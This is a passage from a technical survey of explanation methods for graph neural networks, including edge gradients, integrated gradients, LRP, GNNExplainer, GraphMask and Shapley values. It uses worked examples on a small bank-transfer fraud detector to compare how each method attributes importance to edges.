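Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get alone. For reasonably flexible models such as neural networks, someone who sees only these attributions cannot in general do better than random guessing about how the output responds when an input changes. Increasing an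 input with a positive attribution may not raise the output, and an input with zero attribution may still affect it. The proof covers inputs that vary continuously, not edges that are simply present or absent, but the same failure occurs for edges in the two small detectors. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. An investigator who wants to know what would happen without a transfer would therefore delete it and query the model again.

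The ranking of the edges can also mislead. Suppose twenty interchangeable transfers arrive instead of two, any one of which is enough to add the full 4 points. Each gets 0.2, while c still gets 2. A list of the top five transfers then starts with c, which cannot trigger the alert alone, and includes only four of the twenty that can. A fraud ring could therefore push its transfers down the list by making more of them, without changing the score.

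When edges are weighted, integrated gradients can even give an essential edge zero attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs are transfers of 1 and 3, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the transfer of 1, although deleting the transfer of 3 would also reduce the output to 0.

### Baselines and fractional edges

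The attributions explain the difference from the baseline, so they can change with the baseline. Suppose b is a monthly payment and the bank uses last month's record, which contains only b, as the baseline. The score at this baseline is already 4. On the path to the current record, a gets 0, b gets 0 because it doesn't change, and c gets 2. These attributions reasonably explain what changed since last month, but they no longer explain why the account is above the threshold.

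Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark built on models with known rules, uses all-zero features as its baseline and checks that each model predicts "no pattern" for it. Users of a fraud detector should run the same check, since an account with no transfers may look suspicious. In *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020), Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov add that an empty baseline changes node degrees, which may disturb a model trained on well-connected graphs.

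The baseline problem also affects node features. In *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025) tested integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. On all four of their synthetic datasets, erasing the nodes it ranked as important made the model's predictions stronger on average. They replace the straight path with paths that run from node to node through the graph.

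Integrated gradients follows a path from the baseline to the input through graphs in which every edge is, say, 30% present. In bank records, a transfer is either present or absent, so the model never saw such graphs in training. Yet its behaviour on them determines how the credit is divided among the edges. For example, two models with outputs a · b and a² · b, where a and b are the weights of two edges, agree on every real graph because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Integrated gradients gives a and b ½ each in the first model, but ⅔ and ⅓ in the second.

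In deep models, fractional edges also weaken messages from far away, which have to pass through several of them. Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that integrated gradients therefore systematically underestimates long paths. In a three-layer question-answering model, the method assigned 11% of the total attribution to edges in the first layer and 56% to edges in the last. But switching off the first layer's edges cut the model's accuracy from 59% to 33%, while switching off the last layer's edges cut it only to 52%. Switching off a whole layer is a drastic change, so these accuracies are a rough guide to each layer's importance, but they rank the two layers in the opposite order from the attributions.

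### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) doesn't need a path or fractional edges. It starts with the output and divides it among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and continues back to the input. If h_j is the value of unit j and w_jk is the strength of its connection to unit k, then j receives

R_j = Σ_k (h_j w_jk / Σ_i h_i w_ik) · R_k

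The fractions for each k sum to 1, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. The fractions become unstable when the denominator is close to zero. A common fix is to add a small number ε to the denominator, but *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) warns that the scores become insensitive where ε dominates. Another version, the γ rule, strengthens positive connections by replacing w with w + γ · max(0, w).

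The original detector computes 4 ReLU(a + b) − 4 ReLU(a + b − 1) + 2 ReLU(c). With all transfers present, the three terms are 8, −4 and 2, which are the relevances of the three units. Propagation splits the relevance of the first two units equally between a and b, so each gets (8 − 4)/2 = 2, and c gets 2 from the third unit.

This assumes that the constant −1 inside the second unit gets no share of the relevance. If it does get a share, it receives 4 points and the edges get 0, 0 and 2, the same as their gradients. If the constant gets no share but γ = 1 in the last step, the edges get 2.25, 2.25 and 1.5. The ranking of the edges therefore depends on settings unrelated to the detector.

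The relevance each transfer receives also depends on how the developer wrote the model. The first part of the score could be rewritten as 4 − 4 ReLU(1 − a − b) without changing its value for any set of transfers. When a and b are both present, this ReLU outputs zero and receives no relevance, so if constants take no share, all 6 points go to c. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a serious flaw when a method gives different attributions to models that always produce the same output, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues construct a similar case for a GNN. Someone studying the network's internal steps might accept such differences, but a customer contesting an alert has less reason to, since both versions would have produced the same alert from the same transfers.

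### Walks through the layers

A GNN uses the graph's edges at every layer. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) therefore scores walks instead of single edges. A walk consists of one node per layer, from input to output, and each step either follows an edge or stays at the same node.

Suppose that account P pays Q, Q pays R, and a two-layer model scores R. The walk Q→Q→R carries information about Q itself, and P→Q→R carries information about P through Q. If the first walk has a relevance of 1 and the second has a relevance of 3, the payment from Q to R matters mostly because of where Q's money came from, which could not be seen from a single relevance value for that payment.

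Their method, GNN-LRP, goes backwards along one walk at a time. At each step, it applies the LRP rule with the edge's coefficient included in the fraction, and keeps only the relevance that goes to the next node on the walk. A simpler version, GNN-GI, uses gradient times input at each step. It first computes this product for the last edge of the walk, then treats the result as the output and repeats the calculation for the edge before it.

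Converting walk scores into edge scores also requires choosing how much of each walk's score to give each edge. If each edge gets the full score of every walk that uses it, Q→R gets 4 and P→Q gets 3. In a linear model without degree weighting, these are the leave-one-out values, but they add up to 7 while the output is 4. Dividing each walk's score equally among its edges gives Q→R 2.5 and P→Q 1.5, which add up to 4.

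Schnake and colleagues tested the scores by adding nodes to an empty graph in the order that should raise the output fastest. For a GIN on synthetic graphs, the average output as nodes were added was 3.92 with GNN-LRP, 3.81 with GNNExplainer, 3.23 with GNN-GI and 1.39 with a random order. GNN-LRP also did best in most of their other comparisons. These tests support its estimates for groups of nodes, but none of them involved adding or removing single edges.

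GNN-LRP needs a separate pass for each walk, so scoring every walk takes a lot of computation. If an account has 400 counterparties with no other links, 1,201 walks end at the account in a two-layer model and 162,401 in a three-layer model. In *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) compute the total relevance of all walks inside a chosen subgraph in a single backward pass. They add up the relevance of the subgraph's nodes at each layer before moving to the next, much as (x + y)(u + v) gives the sum of four products without computing each one.

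This requires someone to choose the subgraph first. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2023), Xiong, Schnake and colleagues instead search for the highest-scoring walks, using an approximation when the walks run between nodes rather than individual neurons. Xiong and colleagues later found an exact algorithm that takes about as long as the approximation. On a model that predicts a node's distance from the nearest infected node, the exact search recovered the true infection path in 99% of cases and the approximate search in 91%.

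### GOAt

*GOAt* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2024) writes the model's output as a sum of products and divides each product equally among its factors. If one term is 10 · x · y · z, where x, y and z are edges, removing any of them makes the term zero, so each gets 10/3. An edge's attribution is the sum of its shares over all the terms. He and colleagues show that these terms equal the GNN-GI scores for walks between individual neurons, so GOAt in effect divides these walks' scores among edges.

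ReLU units complicate this because they can be on or off. GOAt treats each unit's state as an extra factor of 1 or 0 and gives that factor an equal share of every product it appears in. It then divides the factor's total equally among the edges within reach of that unit's node.

In the original detector, the products are 4a, 4b, −4a, −4b, 4 and 2c, each multiplied by a switch. Each edge receives half of every product that contains it, which gives 0 to a, 0 to b and 1 to c. The other 5 points go to the switches, which pass 5/3 to each transfer. With final values of about 1.67, 1.67 and 2.67, c ranks first, but part of its credit comes from switches it cannot affect. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the equal division is an approximation, since they see no straightforward way to determine each edge's exact effect on a switch.

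| Method | Original detector (a, b, c) | Variant (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge gradient | 0, 0, 2 | 4, 4, 2 |
| Integrated gradients from the empty graph | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| LRP, γ = 0, no share for constants | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| GOAt | 1.67, 1.67, 2.67 | 2.33, 2.33, 1.33 |

GOAt needs no training, and its attributions satisfy completeness. In tests on GCNs, removing its top-ranked edges lowered the predicted probability more than removing those chosen by any competing explainer, at every explanation size. This is evidence that its explanations are necessary, but the test doesn't measure whether they are sufficient. GOAt requires an expert to work out the products separately for each GNN design, whereas a plain edge gradient needs only a model that accepts edge weights.

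## Learned edge masks

A gradient describes the model at one point, with every edge fully present. Mask methods also give each edge a weight between 0 and 1, but they adjust the weights step by step to find a small set of edges that still produces the model's prediction. Ying and colleagues introduced the first general method of this kind for GNNs, GNNExplainer, in 2019, and several later explainers reuse its objective.

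### How GNNExplainer works

The method starts from the idea that a good explanation is a small subgraph S with high mutual information with the model's prediction Y:

MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the model gives one class a probability of 1. The model is fixed, so H(Y) doesn't change, and the best subgraph is the one that makes the model's prediction least uncertain.

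This formula is flawed if taken literally, because entropy is also low when the model assigns a high probability to the opposite class. Suppose the three-transfer detector converts its score s into an alert probability of 1/(1 + e^(3−s)), which reaches 50% at the threshold of 3. The probability is 95% with all three transfers and 5% with none. The entropy is the same in both cases, so an empty graph would explain the alert as well as the full one. Ying and colleagues avoid this in practice by minimising the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the predicted class on the reduced graph. The cross-entropy is 0.05 for the full graph and 3.05 for the empty one.

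An account with 400 transfers has 2^400 possible subgraphs, so GNNExplainer replaces the choice of a subgraph with a weight for each edge. It treats each weight as the probability that the edge is present, independently of the others. It should average the loss over many random subgraphs, but it computes the loss once, on a graph whose edges have these fractional weights. Ying and colleagues justify this shortcut by assuming convexity. They acknowledge that neural networks violate this assumption, but report that the method often finds good explanations anyway.

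The shortcut changes the result when edges are redundant. If a and b are each present half the time, a quarter of the random subgraphs contain neither, so together they add 3 points on average. On the fractional graph, with both weights at ½, they add the full 4 points.

The complete loss has two penalties:

−log p + α · (sum of the weights) + β · (average entropy of the weights)

The size penalty α favours small explanations. The entropy penalty β is highest for a weight of ½ and zero for weights of 0 and 1, so it pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. Each round of gradient descent runs the model on the weighted graph, backpropagates the loss to the weights and adjusts them slightly. GNNExplainer can learn a similar mask for node features at the same time.

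After the last round, the method drops the edges with low weights and returns the rest, which may no longer trigger the alert. For example, if a and b both end at ½, a cutoff just above ½ removes both and leaves only c, which doesn't trigger the alert on its own.

### A choice between equal transfers

With the original detector, α = 0.05 and no entropy penalty, small changes to a or b don't affect the score while a + b is above 1. Only the size penalty acts on them, so both shrink. They stop at a + b = 1, because shrinking further would lower the score, and that loss would outweigh the reduction in the penalty. Transfer c stays at 1 because its 2 points outweigh the penalty.

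Every split with a + b = 1 has the same score of 6 and the same total weight, and therefore the same loss, so the starting weights determine which split training reaches. Common implementations start with random weights that average ½. If a starts at 0.7 and b at 0.5, and both fall at the same rate, they end at 0.6 and 0.4. Swapping the starting weights swaps the final ones. With a cutoff of 0.5, the investigator then sees transfer a in one run and transfer b in the next, although neither the account nor the detector has changed.

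The entropy penalty makes this arbitrary choice look like a firm finding. Along the line a + b = 1, it pushes the larger weight to 1 and the smaller one to 0. A strong entropy penalty can instead push both weights to 1 before the size penalty shrinks them, if both start well above ½. With β = 1, this happens when both start at 0.6. Different runs with the same settings can therefore return a, b or both.

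The result also depends on α. At α = 0.6, the size penalty removes c but still leaves a + b = 1, so the mask explains the alert but no longer the whole score. The investigator can't tell from the output whether the mask explains the alert or the whole score.

In the variant, where a and b add 4 points only as a pair, the starting weights can make the explanation wrong. With fractional weights, the pair contributes 4 · max(0, a + b − 1). If a + b starts below 1, neither weight affects the score, and the size penalty shrinks both to 0. The mask then keeps only c, which is not enough for an alert. If a + b starts above 1, both weights rise to 1. Without an entropy penalty, the method misses the pair about half the time, because the starting weights average ½.

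In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) tested stability by running explainers repeatedly on the same input. On node classification, GNNExplainer's edge weights had an average stability of 0.96, where 1 means identical. Gradient methods scored 1.00 because they involve no randomness. But a high score doesn't guarantee that users see the same edges each time. For example, if transfers a, b and c get weights of 0.51, 0.49 and 1 in one run and 0.49, 0.51 and 1 in another, stability is 0.99 on this measure, yet a cutoff of 0.5 keeps a and c in the first run and b and c in the second.

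### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer must learn a new mask for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead train one small network, PGExplainer, to produce masks for many inputs. For each edge, PGExplainer takes as input the numbers the GNN computed for the nodes at both ends, and also those for the node being explained if the prediction is about a single node. It outputs a single number, ω, and a higher ω makes the edge more likely to be in the explanation.

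During training, PGExplainer draws a random weight for each edge:

w = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω) / τ)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is the temperature. When τ is near 0, almost every weight is close to 0 or 1, and if ω = 1, the weight is close to 1 in 73% of draws. The formula is smooth, so backpropagation can still adjust the network. The loss is the cross-entropy between the GNN's original output and its output on the sampled graphs, plus size and entropy penalties like those of GNNExplainer.

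Sampling nearly whole edges avoids half-present transfers. Transfers a and b also get the same ω because their senders have identical features and no other links, so the network receives the same input for both. If c is always present and the size penalty is 0.05 per expected edge, the best shared probability for a and b is 0.95, because a lower value would too often remove both and end the alert.

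Once trained, PGExplainer explains a new prediction in one pass through its network. Luo and colleagues found it up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer, not counting training time. However, the pass doesn't check whether the selected edges preserve the prediction. An account unlike those in the training set could get a poor explanation, and this could go unnoticed unless someone runs the detector on the selected transfers.

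PGExplainer also recovered planted patterns better, with a relative improvement in AUROC of up to 24.7% over the best competing method. In one molecule that causes mutations, it selected both nitro groups, while GNNExplainer selected carbon rings and part of one nitro group. Luo and colleagues count the rings as a mistake because they occur in both classes of molecule. This makes GNNExplainer's answer less plausible, but the comparison doesn't test whether the GNN still used the rings.

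### GraphMask

GraphMask, the method of Schlichtkrull and colleagues, also trains one network for many inputs, but it makes a separate decision about each edge in each layer. A small network reads the current numbers of both nodes and the message between them, and outputs a gate z that is nearly always close to 0 or 1. GraphMask then replaces the message m with

z · m + (1 − z) · b

where b is a learned vector that stands in for every dropped message in that layer. Simply deleting messages could disturb a model that expects many neighbours. The stand-in creates a risk of its own, because it can carry evidence. If someone trained GraphMask only on accounts with alerts, b could learn to trigger the alert with every real message gone. Training on ordinary accounts as well limits this.

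Training minimizes the number of open gates while keeping the output within a set tolerance of the original. The user chooses this tolerance, which is easier to interpret than a penalty like α.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that a separate search for each input suffers from "hindsight bias". Because the search has access to the final answer, it can find a small subgraph that gives the same answer in a way the model didn't use. They tested this on star-shaped graphs with 6 to 12 coloured edges. The model had to predict whether one given colour, say black, was more common than another, say blue. It was always right, so it must have counted all the black and blue edges, and a faithful explanation has to include them all when black is more common.

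| Method | Kept edges that were relevant | Relevant edges that were kept |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search for the largest removable set | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask, optimised separately for each graph | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| GraphMask, trained across graphs | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |

GNNExplainer kept a single black edge, which is enough for the answer "more black than blue". That edge is a correct smallest sufficient set, but it does not show that the model counted. The trained version of GraphMask avoided this problem because each gate depends only on information available at its layer, before the final answer. It must also treat identical messages alike, so in the three-transfer detector it would keep either both a and b or neither.

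These gates show which kinds of message the model uses. If an account receives twenty interchangeable suspicious transfers, GraphMask will list all twenty. This list is faithful, but the investigator doesn't learn from it that one transfer would have been enough.

On the three-layer question-answering model from the discussion of integrated gradients, GraphMask dropped 73% of the edges and changed accuracy by 0.4%. About 52% of the edges it kept were in the first layer, whose removal hurt the model most. GNNExplainer put only 4% of its total weight in that layer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also retrained GraphMask with five random seeds and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.65 on this model and 0.74 and 0.79 on two models of sentence structure, so retraining changes some decisions. GraphMask was also the least stable explainer in the tests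 by Nerini and colleagues, at 0.86 on node classification.

### Masks and the sign of the gradient

GNNExplainer learns its mask by following gradients, so the mask may contain little information beyond the gradients themselves. He and colleagues prove a version of this for GNNs that sum messages and choose between two classes. With a single linear layer, GNNExplainer's mutual information objective is highest when the subgraph contains exactly the edges with positive gradients, which push the output towards the predicted class.

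For deeper models, they consider one edge at a time and hold the other weights fixed. The best weight is 1 if the edge's gradient is positive at every weight from 0 to 1, and 0 if it is negative throughout that range. The size of the gradient doesn't matter, so an edge that adds 0.1 points gets the same weight of 1 as an edge that adds 10.

The penalties change this only slightly. The size penalty pushes every weight down with a constant force, so an edge stays in the mask only if raising its weight reduces the cross-entropy faster than α. The entropy penalty has no effect at ½, the average starting weight. After the first step, it speeds up whatever movement that step began.

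He and colleagues tested the theory by comparing GNNExplainer's masks with a simple rule, Positive Gradients, which gives an edge a weight of 1 if its gradient is above a small cut-off and 0 otherwise. They measured the cosine similarity between the masks, which is 1 when two masks are proportional.

In the first test, each graph had 2,000 nodes, of which 10 were red, 10 were blue and the rest were grey. A one-layer linear model predicted whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. The similarity was 0.998, and it stayed the same when a third colour was added. This confirms the theorem under nearly the conditions it assumes. The test used no entropy penalty, a size penalty lowered to 0.001 and a high learning rate so that the masks would converge.

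The second test used a four-layer model with ReLU units and GNNExplainer's usual penalties. Each random graph had 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, and the model predicted a node's distance from the nearest infected node. The similarity was 0.847. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because masks without negative weights tend to have a high cosine similarity anyway. If 70% of the edges had positive gradients, a mask with the same weight on every edge would already score 0.84. It is therefore useful that He and colleagues include full and random masks in their comparison.

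They then trained GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to five layers on eight real datasets. For one node in the citation network Cora, the similarity was 0.957. The theorem's condition mostly holds in node classification. In graph classification, the sign changes described earlier affect almost every edge, so little can be concluded from the theorem about individual edges. GNNExplainer's masks still resembled Positive Gradients on the graph classification datasets. He and colleagues suggest that the penalties, which favour small masks with weights near 0 or 1, may still lead GNNExplainer to keep edges with positive gradients at full weight.

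The theory mostly covers linear models with two classes, and He and colleagues note that treating edges one at a time can miss dependencies between them. In the three-transfer detector, for example, when b has full weight, the gradient of a is 0 whatever the weight of a, so neither case of the theorem applies. Positive Gradients returns only c, which cannot trigger the alert, whereas GNNExplainer with α = 0.05 also gives weight to a, b or both. For redundant edges, the optimisation therefore adds information that the gradients at the full graph lack, though its choice of edges may be arbitrary.

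A mask that mostly records gradient signs should be poor at ranking edges. Nerini and colleagues deleted edges in each explainer's order and counted how often the output fell faster than with a random order. On node classification, this happened at 54% of steps for GNNExplainer, 43% for GraphMask and 87% for integrated gradients. The two low figures are somewhat pessimistic because ties count as failures. Nerini and colleagues attribute the low figures to a lack of access to the model's internals, but GNNExplainer backpropagates through the model and GraphMask reads its hidden activations. For GNNExplainer, the loss of information about gradient size is a more likely reason. GNNExplainer had beaten gradients and attention weights by 17.1% on average on the synthetic graphs of Ying and colleagues, but that test measured recovery of the planted pattern, not the model's response to deletions.

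### A separate weight for each layer

He and colleagues also studied explanations that, like GraphMask's, give an edge a separate weight in each layer. This is the setting in which gradients equal leave-one-out values in a linear GNN, because a message crosses only one edge per layer, so its contribution is proportional to each weight when the others stay fixed.

Turning these values into one score per edge brings back the double counting that a shared weight causes. Suppose a message crosses the same edge in both layers of a two-layer model and adds 1 point to the output. Both layerwise gradients are 1, so their sum is 2, although removing the edge from both layers lowers the output by only 1 point.

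Within one layer of a linear model, removing several edges lowers the output by the sum of their gradients. This rule can fail with ReLU units. In the one-layer three-transfer detector, edges a and b both have gradients of 0, but removing both lowers the output by 4 points. He and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks by assuming that each unit is on independently with the same probability, but the detector's units don't meet this assumption. On the infection task, layerwise gradients and leave-one-out values were still very similar in every layer.

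### Evidence against the output

Suppose the account in the original detector also receives a salary payment d that lowers the score from 6 to 5. GNNExplainer reduces the weight of d to 0, because this raises the probability of an alert and so lowers the loss. A transfer that has no effect on the score also gets a weight of 0, because of the size penalty. The investigator cannot tell the two apart, and the masked graph supports the alert more strongly than the real record does.

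A loss like PGExplainer's, which compares the masked output with the model's original probability, doesn't reward this overshooting. But with fractional weights, the size penalty still favours removing d. The mask can reach the correct score of 5 with a + b = 1 and c = ½, which takes less total weight than keeping c and d at 1.

*Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) raises the related objection that GNNExplainer's scores can only be positive and so don't show the direction of an edge's effect. When the conditions of the theorem on gradient signs hold, a high weight means that the edge supports the prediction, and only a low weight is ambiguous.

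He and colleagues recover the evidence against a prediction by running GNNExplainer a second time with the opposite class as its target. In the red-and-blue task, the second mask kept the edges that the first had removed. Subtracting the second mask from the first gave signed scores with a cosine similarity of 0.974 to the raw gradients.

For a fraud alert, the second run would search for transfers that make the account appear normal, which could help a customer contest the alert. But this run needs a very small size penalty. Once the second mask has removed a, b and c, the detector gives a 95% probability that the account is normal, and d adds little to that probability. With α = 0.05, the size penalty would remove d as well.

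With more than two classes, someone also has to choose the opposing class. In the three-colour version of the task, even the plain gradients for red gave no edge from another colour a negative value, because the model could collect evidence for each colour separately. In such a model, a blue neighbour counts against red only by making blue more likely.

### Redundant edges in a neutrino detector

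Redundancy may also explain a failure in particle physics. In *NuGraph2 with Explainability*, Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues (2025) applied GNNExplainer to NuGraph2, a GNN that identifies the type of particle that left each trace of energy in a neutrino detector. The traces are the nodes, and a geometric rule connects nearby traces into triangles, so an edge doesn't necessarily have a physical meaning. NuGraph2 classifies 95% of the traces correctly.

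They extended GNNExplainer to learn six masks together, covering the graphs from three detector planes and the links between the planes. The edge weights were nearly uniform, so no part of the graph stood out. For one event in which the model had misidentified a whole particle track, Fid+ was 0.962 and Fid− was 0.960, meaning the output collapsed both when they removed the explanation and when they kept only the explanation. Restricting the method to one particle type, or to the misclassified traces, gave almost the same values.

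Voetberg and colleagues took the two scores as a sign that every part of the graph was important, but the uniform mask could also explain them. If every weight is close to ½, the mask and its complement are nearly identical, so both tests run the model on nearly the same graph, with every edge at about half strength. The scores then contain no information about individual edges.

They attribute the failure to the graph's many redundant edges. To test this, they limited the number of edges per node and compared the classification results. A limit of 20 made no significant difference, and a limit of 12 made results very slightly worse, although it removed about 13% of the edges in most graphs. This supports the hypothesis for the nodes with the most edges, but it leaves most edges untested. Dropping edges at random did not preserve the model's performance, so the redundancy is probably not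 spread evenly over the graph.

Redundancy could produce such a mask. Suppose twenty interchangeable transfers arrive, any one of which is enough to add the full 4 points. If all their weights start at ½ and there is no entropy penalty, the size penalty shrinks the weights until they add up to 1, leaving each at 0.05. The masked graph keeps its full score, but a cut at 0.5 removes all twenty transfers, and the alert disappears.

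## Shapley values for edges and subgraphs

When several transfers are interchangeable, leave-one-out gives each one zero, and a learned mask may keep one more or less at random. The Shapley value gives them equal credit. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players divide a joint payoff. For a graph model, the edges can be the players, and the payoff of a set S is the output f(S) when the graph contains only the edges in S. An edge's Shapley value is the change in f when that edge is added, averaged over all orders in which the edges could be added.

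Three transfers can be added in six orders. In the original detector, a adds 4 points in the three orders where it comes before b and nothing in the other three, so its value is 2. Similarly, b adds 4 points only when it comes before a, so its value is also 2. Transfer c adds 2 points in every order, so its value is 2 as well.

For n edges, the formula is

φ_e = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with e) − f(S) ]

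where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain e. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the edges in S come before e. Every set size from 0 to n − 1 gets the same total weight, so the case that leave-one-out tests, with all other edges present, counts for only 1/n.

### Four axioms

Shapley proved that this is the only division with four properties. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) lists them as efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity.

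Efficiency means that the values add up to f(all edges) − f(no edges), a property called completeness in integrated gradients. By symmetry, two edges that make the same difference to every set get the same value, so a and b always tie. The dummy axiom gives zero to an edge that never changes the output. Linearity means that if a bank averages the scores of two detectors, each edge's value is the average of its values for the two detectors.

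The converse of the dummy axiom is false, because an edge can have a Shapley value of 0 and still affect the score. Suppose a detector adds 4 points for a large payment without a refund, or for a refund without a large payment, but nothing when both are present. Whichever edge is added first raises the score by 4, and the second lowers it by 4, so averaging over both orders gives each edge a Shapley value of 0. But when both are present, deleting either one raises the score by 4.

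*Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026) applies Shapley values to edges in particle physics and describes the resulting division as mathematically fair. It is fair in the sense of the four axioms, which were meant for people who have to split a payoff. An investigator has no payoff to split and usually wants to know what the detector would have done if the transfers had been different.

### Redundant or jointly needed

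In the variant, a adds 4 points only if it comes after b, which again happens in half of the orders. The Shapley values are therefore 2, 2 and 2 in both detectors, so they don't show that either a or b is enough in the original while the variant requires both.

Explaining the alert instead of the score doesn't help with this. If the payoff is 1 when there is an alert and 0 otherwise, the Shapley values are ½, ½ and 0 in both detectors. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* estimates Shapley values for missing edges and interprets a highly negative value as a sign that removing the edge will change the prediction. For transfer a, this value is −½ in both detectors, but removing a ends the alert only in the variant.

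A second number for each pair of edges solves the problem. For edges a and b and a set T of other edges, the joint effect is

f(T with a and b) − f(T with a) − f(T with b) + f(T)

The Shapley interaction index averages this joint effect over all sets T. For a and b, the effect is −4 in the original detector and +4 in the variant, whether or not c is present, so the index has the same values. Muschalik and colleagues explain that a negative joint effect indicates redundancy and a positive one indicates synergy.

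Möbius interactions also divide the whole score among single edges and groups of edges, giving each group only the part that its smaller subsets don't explain. In the original detector, they are 4 for a, 4 for b, −4 for the pair and 2 for c. In the variant, they are 0, 0, 4 and 2. Both lists add up to 6, and the investigator can use either one to work out what happens to that detector's score when any transfer is missing.

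This gets much harder with many redundant edges. If twenty interchangeable transfers arrive and any one of them adds the full 4 points, the interaction index for each pair is only −0.21, because a third transfer usually makes both superfluous. The Möbius interactions are still exact, but more than a million of them are non-zero, each +4 or −4.

### The score and the alert

The values for the alert show that c matters to the score but not to the decision, since c gets 2 points of the score and none of the alert. Using the alert as the payoff also fixes the top-five list in the example with twenty transfers. When the score is the payoff, the Shapley values are the same as with integrated gradients and c leads the list, but when the alert is the payoff, each of the twenty gets 0.05 and c gets 0.

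Changing the threshold can reverse the ranking. If the bank raised its threshold from 3 to 5, the original detector would need c and at least one of a and b to raise an alert. The Shapley values for the alert would then be ⅔ for c and ⅙ each for a and b. The score and its Shapley values would stay the same, so an explainer that uses only the score cannot reflect the reversal.

### Whole edges and fractional edges

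Integrated gradients also gives 2, 2 and 2 for both detectors, but the two methods don't always agree. Suppose two transfers, a and b, produce a score of max(0, 2a + b − 1), which is 1 for a alone, 0 for b alone and 2 for both. Transfer a adds 1 point if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. Transfer b adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. On the path that integrated gradients follows, the score stays at 0 until both transfers are one-third present. The gradients are then 2 for a and 1 for b over the remaining two-thirds of the path, so a gets 4/3 and b gets 2/3.

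The results differ because the methods use different intermediate graphs between the empty graph and the full one. Integrated gradients makes every edge partly present. The Shapley value is what the same procedure gives if each edge is either fully present or absent, with a probability of being present that rises from 0 to 1. If p and q are the probabilities for a and b, the average score is p + pq. Its slopes are 1 + q for a and p for b, which average 1.5 and 0.5 along the path.

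Shapley values therefore do not depend on a model's output for half a transfer. The two models with outputs a · b and a² · b both get Shapley values of ½ for both a and b, although integrated gradients gives them different attributions.

| Method | Original detector (a, b, c) | Variant (a, b, c) | max(0, 2a + b − 1) (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 2 | 4, 4, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.33, 0.67 |
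| Shapley value | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Interaction of a and b | −4 | +4 | +1 |

### Sampling and regression

Exact Shapley values require the model's output on every subset of the edges, which means about a billion model calls for 30 edges and about 10^120 for 400.

The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to draw random orders of the edges, add the edges one at a time in each order, and average each edge's contributions. Each order takes one model call per edge, plus one for the empty graph, so 100 orders of 400 edges take about 40,000 calls. The contributions in any single order already add up to the correct total, so a correct total doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. In the original detector, edge a contributes either 4 or 0 in each order, so its average over 100 orders has a standard error of 0.2.

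Drawing the sets by tossing a coin for each edge gives an average contribution called the Banzhaf value, which differs from the Shapley value. With twenty interchangeable transfers, one transfer contributes only if the coin tosses exclude the other nineteen, so its average contribution is less than 0.00001 points, compared with a Shapley value of 0.2.

Kernel SHAP, a method for explaining models of all kinds, uses regression. It runs the model on many sets and fits a formula that gives each edge a fixed number of points and adds up the points of the edges present. A set of k edges gets the weight

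(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of that size. With these weights, and with the fit forced to be exact for the empty and full graphs, the fitted points are the Shapley values. The errors of the fit contain what the values leave out. For a alone, the formula predicts 2 points in both small detectors, while the true score is 4 in the original and 0 in the variant. An explainer that also reported these errors would at least warn the investigator that the edges don't act independently.

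### GNNShap

*GNNShap* (Akkas and Azad, 2024) applies this regression to edges. It treats each arc as a player, so an undirected edge counts as two. It first discards arcs whose messages cannot reach the node being explained. On the citation network Cora, this removes an average of 78 arcs per node and leaves 159. It also avoids about 20% of model calls by skipping sampled sets that contain no arc into that node, since the output is then the same as for an empty graph.

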